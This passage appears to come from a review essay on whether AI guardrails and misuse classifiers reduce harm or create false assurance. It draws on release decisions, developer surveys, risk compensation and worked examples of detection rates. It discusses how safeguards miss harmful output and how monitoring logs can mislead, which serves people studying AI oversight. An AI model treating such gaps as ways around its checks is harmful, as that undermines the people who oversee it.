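The clearest evidence that guardrails affect decisions comes from Anthropic. In April 2026, it released Claude Mythos Preview only to a limited group of organisations that defend or supply critical software. It said it hoped to offer similar capabilities to all users once its safeguards could reliably prevent misuse. In June, Anthropic judged its new safeguards "robust enough for a general release" and launched Fable 5. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that less than three months earlier, the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient.

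In November, Anthropic's classifiers led to the opposite decision. Chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models, its most advanced ones (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Its misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". Johnson reports a six-week delay, which Amodei said the company could extend if it wasn't satisfied with its safety and security progress by January. Anthropic had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

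Anthropic had stated the condition in April, before it made either decision, which makes it more believable that the safeguards mattered. But this is one company's account of itself, and Amodei's statement doesn't define the standard, so outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic applied the same one in June and November. Amodei called such delays costly, although Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company's shares rose on the news. If investors reward visible caution, a pause costs a company less than the lost sales suggest.

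Whether a filter that makes a release possible also reduces harm depends on what the company would have done without the filter, as these invented figures show.

| Decision | Attempts at serious misuse per year | Share blocked | Successful attempts per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release to 1,000 vetted users, no filter | 0.1 | 0% | 0.1 |
| Release to 10 million users, no filter | 1,000 | 0% | 1,000 |
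| Release to 10 million users, with filter | 1,000 | 99% | 10 |

If the company would have released the model to everyone anyway, the filter cuts successful misuse from 1,000 cases to 10. If it would otherwise have kept the model restricted, the filter raises misuse from 0.1 cases to 10 by leading to a wider release, even though it works very well. The wider release might still be worthwhile, because the table leaves out everything useful that 10 million people could do with the model. But a high block rate alone can't justify that release.

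The philosophical paper *AI Safety* (2024) makes a more general version of this argument. It compares AI safety measures to a climber's chalk, which lets her climb higher and therefore fall further. A safety measure could make things worse if it delays an AI system's first failure until the system is more powerful, and if more powerful systems do more harm when they fail.

The argument depends on assumptions that may not hold. A first failure can be small enough to learn from, as when Anthropic retrained its Fable 5 classifier after Amazon's finding. Developers can also stop before they take on too much risk. In November, Anthropic tested its safeguards, found them inadequate and paused general release.

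### The argument that guardrails create false assurance

Burt and colleagues argue that data scientists under time pressure often add guardrails to a powerful general-purpose model and treat them as the main safety measure instead of a backup. They warn that an organisation that relies only on guardrails for safety "may just be managing appearances". They give no data, so their claim needs evidence from other sources.

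The full argument that guardrails do harm through false assurance has four premises: a team takes a good benchmark score to mean that its application is protected; it then tests or restricts the application less; the supplier and the deployer each leave the remaining risks to the other; and, as a result, people suffer more harm than they would have without the guardrail. A team could be overconfident even if the last three premises were false, so evidence of overconfidence doesn't by itself show that guardrails do harm.

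### Do teams mistake a score for protection?

Guardrail scores can mislead. IBM's self-harm detector had a precision of 96% on its own test data but only 30% to 38% on the InstructLab proposals. Precision usually falls when a detector moves from benchmarks to live traffic. Its 100% detection rate for self-harm content in those proposals may also overstate its protection, because the published precision figures would fit as few as 17 passages of such content. Catching all 17 is compatible with a true miss rate of up to 16%.

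There is less evidence that developers are misled. In the Microsoft survey, 49.7% of respondents reported a significant gap between their offline and live measurements. One interviewee said that engineers often made the opposite mistake of treating a benchmark like an ordinary software test, in which every case has to pass. Pan and colleagues found that 75% of teams didn't use formal benchmarks and relied instead on expert feedback or comparisons between live versions. Those teams can't have trusted a benchmark score too much, but they might still trust a guardrail simply because they have one, which seems closer to what the Microsoft engineer with three levels of guardrail was doing.

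Research on AI coding tools offers an analogy. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) cites earlier findings that developers can have unfounded trust in the security of AI-written code and generally have trouble spotting security problems. If people overestimate code they can read, they may overestimate a classifier even more, because its misses usually leave nothing to inspect. But a developer who installs a guardrail has already accepted that the main model can go wrong. The analogy can't show whether developers trust guardrails too much, but it is a reason to measure their confidence directly.

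### Do they test or restrict less?

No study has measured this directly. The nearest example comes from Microsoft, where some teams used a language model to judge another model's output even when a more exact check was available, such as a syntax check for generated code. Nahar and colleagues warn that people who rely too heavily on these automated judges may overlook errors. The teams used the judges mainly to evaluate their products, so the example shows one test replacing a better one but doesn't show that guardrails replace testing.

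A security manager in Thurner and colleagues' study expected staff to skip one review because the tool had been working well, then another, until the model was making decisions without anyone noticing. This was a prediction, but a few participants admitted they didn't always check the output. Most still described human review as normal practice, and almost all gave over-reliance the highest risk rating. People who worry about over-reliance may be better at resisting it, though participants also blamed tiredness and time pressure, which awareness doesn't remove.

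Road safety provides the best-known analogy. According to the theory of risk compensation, people behave more dangerously when a safety measure makes them feel protected. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which applies lessons from past technological disasters to AI, notes that seatbelts and other safety features can lead to riskier behaviour by the people who use them. However, the effect isn't universal. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) summarises a review published by Hedlund in 2000, which found risk compensation in some contexts and not in others. It depended on four factors:

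- how visible the safety measure is
- how effective people think it is
- whether they have a reason to change their behaviour
- how much control they have over the situation

Development teams could easily meet all four conditions. They know the guardrail is there, they may believe it works, they save time by testing less, and they decide how much testing to do. But the comparison with drivers is imperfect, because a driver who speeds risks being hurt, whereas most of the harm from a carelessly built chatbot falls on its users and other people. A developer's caution may therefore depend less on a sense of personal danger than on deadlines, professional standards and the risk of a lawsuit.

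Competition could explain why developers test so little, even if guardrails give them no false assurance. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which participants could develop AI safely or take a faster, unsafe route. They often chose the unsafe route, even when the maximum risk to themselves was at its highest setting. The game is also only an analogy, because it has no real customers or products. But many of the security staff in Thurner's study said economic pressure was driving their organisations to adopt AI.

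A future comparison of teams could find that those with filters test less, even if the filters aren't the cause. Suppose tight deadlines lead some teams to buy a ready-made filter and also to cut testing from four weeks to one. Removing the filter wouldn't restore the three lost weeks, and those teams would then have no filter either.

### Does responsibility slip between supplier and deployer?

A deployer often can't tell what its supplier has covered. *Fence* (2026), which proposes small guardrail models for particular applications, describes the content filters built into commercial models as black boxes with fixed definitions. It argues that deployers need their own guardrails as well. A retailer might assume that its model provider's filter protects customers' addresses, while the provider assumes that each business controls access to its own records. The addresses could then be left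 unprotected even if both companies do their own jobs properly.

Thurner and colleagues recorded similar thinking among users. One security engineer worried that a biased model might miss rare, sophisticated attacks, but felt unable to act because the training data was the model company's business. A chief security officer asked whether the analyst, the manager, the security chief or the vendor would be responsible if a model's mistake let in an attacker. Both remarks show uncertainty about who should deal with a risk, but neither was about a guardrail model, and they aren't evidence that the uncertainty caused an incident.

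Some suppliers try to prevent the misunderstanding. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) presents a guardrail called RouteGuard and states that it should be part of a broader safety process, not a complete replacement for human oversight in high-stakes applications. Such a warning helps only if the deployer assigns the oversight to someone. IBM did so for InstructLab, where the bot held suspicious proposals until a reviewer had checked them. If nobody had been responsible for the review, the proposals would have been delayed rather than let through.

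Central services can clarify or obscure who is responsible. Microsoft maintains shared guardrail lists, which set a common standard across its products and save teams work. This is sensible because a specialist group can probably maintain a list of forbidden terms better than dozens of product teams. But each product team still has to work out which of its hazards the shared lists leave out. The retailer could do this by writing a person's name beside each hazard, including those its suppliers say they cover.

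### Does harm rise?

A less careful team can still be safer with a guardrail than a careful team without one. Let *s* be the share of harmful failures that the guardrail stops, and *r* the proportional increase in failures because the team has become less careful. Compared with having no guardrail, the remaining harm is

(1 − *s*) × (1 + *r*)

Harm rises only if *r* is greater than *s*/(1 − *s*). The table applies this to three of the detection rates that Le Jeune and colleagues measured on 68 real chatbot failures.

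| System | Share of failures caught | Increase in failures that would cancel the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 12% | 13% |
| Llama Guard with Prompt Guard | 43% | 74% |
| GPT-4o with a list of the hazards | 90% | 871% |

A team using the weakest system would lose all the benefit if it became only slightly more careless, while a team using the best would have to cause nearly ten times as many failures to lose it. False assurance is therefore most dangerous when a guardrail covers few of an application's real hazards. The calculation assumes that the guardrail catches the extra failures as often as the original ones and acts in time.

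Nobody has measured *r*, and it can't be estimated from incident reports because they seldom record how much testing developers skipped. Guardrails may therefore increase harm, but the claim is unsupported. An increase is more plausible when a deployer uses a general filter on an application with unusual risks than when it has tested the classifier on its application's own hazards.

### What guardrails add, and what their logs reveal

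Defenders of guardrails can reply that testing before release could never be enough. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that nobody can list every sequence of actions a flexible agent might take, and that thorough testing of long tasks costs more than most deployers can afford. It concludes that someone has to assess an agent's actions while it works, and it favours closer human supervision. A guardrail can support that supervision by holding doubtful actions for a person to review, as IBM's bot did with doubtful proposals. This gives the team a check it wouldn't otherwise have had, even if the team trusts it too much.

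Developers can also learn about their own applications from guardrails. DeLuca and colleagues trained the first version of a self-harm detector partly on Reddit posts, then ran it on IBM's internal logs, which held more than 156 million prompts and replies. People checked the items it flagged and separated real cases from false alarms. The team trained the next version on both, with the false alarms as a separate category so that the detector could learn the difference.

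The checkers saw only what the first detector had flagged, so they could correct its false alarms but not its misses. A team that relied on logs of flagged items might see fewer false alarms every month and conclude that the guardrail was improving, even though its miss rate stayed the same.

Logs are also useless if nobody can read them. In the Microsoft survey, 36.4% of respondents had tried automatic alerts for problems, somewhat fewer than had tried guardrails. Privacy rules prevented some developers from seeing business customers' conversations with the models. One interviewee's team struggled to judge how sensitive its guardrails were and learned of over-blocking from a frequent user's complaint in a blog post.

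When developers can read the logs, the most valuable change they make may be to something other than the classifier. Suppose the retailer's output check blocks 40 replies a week because they contain another customer's address. If the retailer counts these as 40 successes and changes nothing else, it has false assurance, because the check probably misses some addresses too. It could instead find out why the chatbot can look up those addresses and remove its access.
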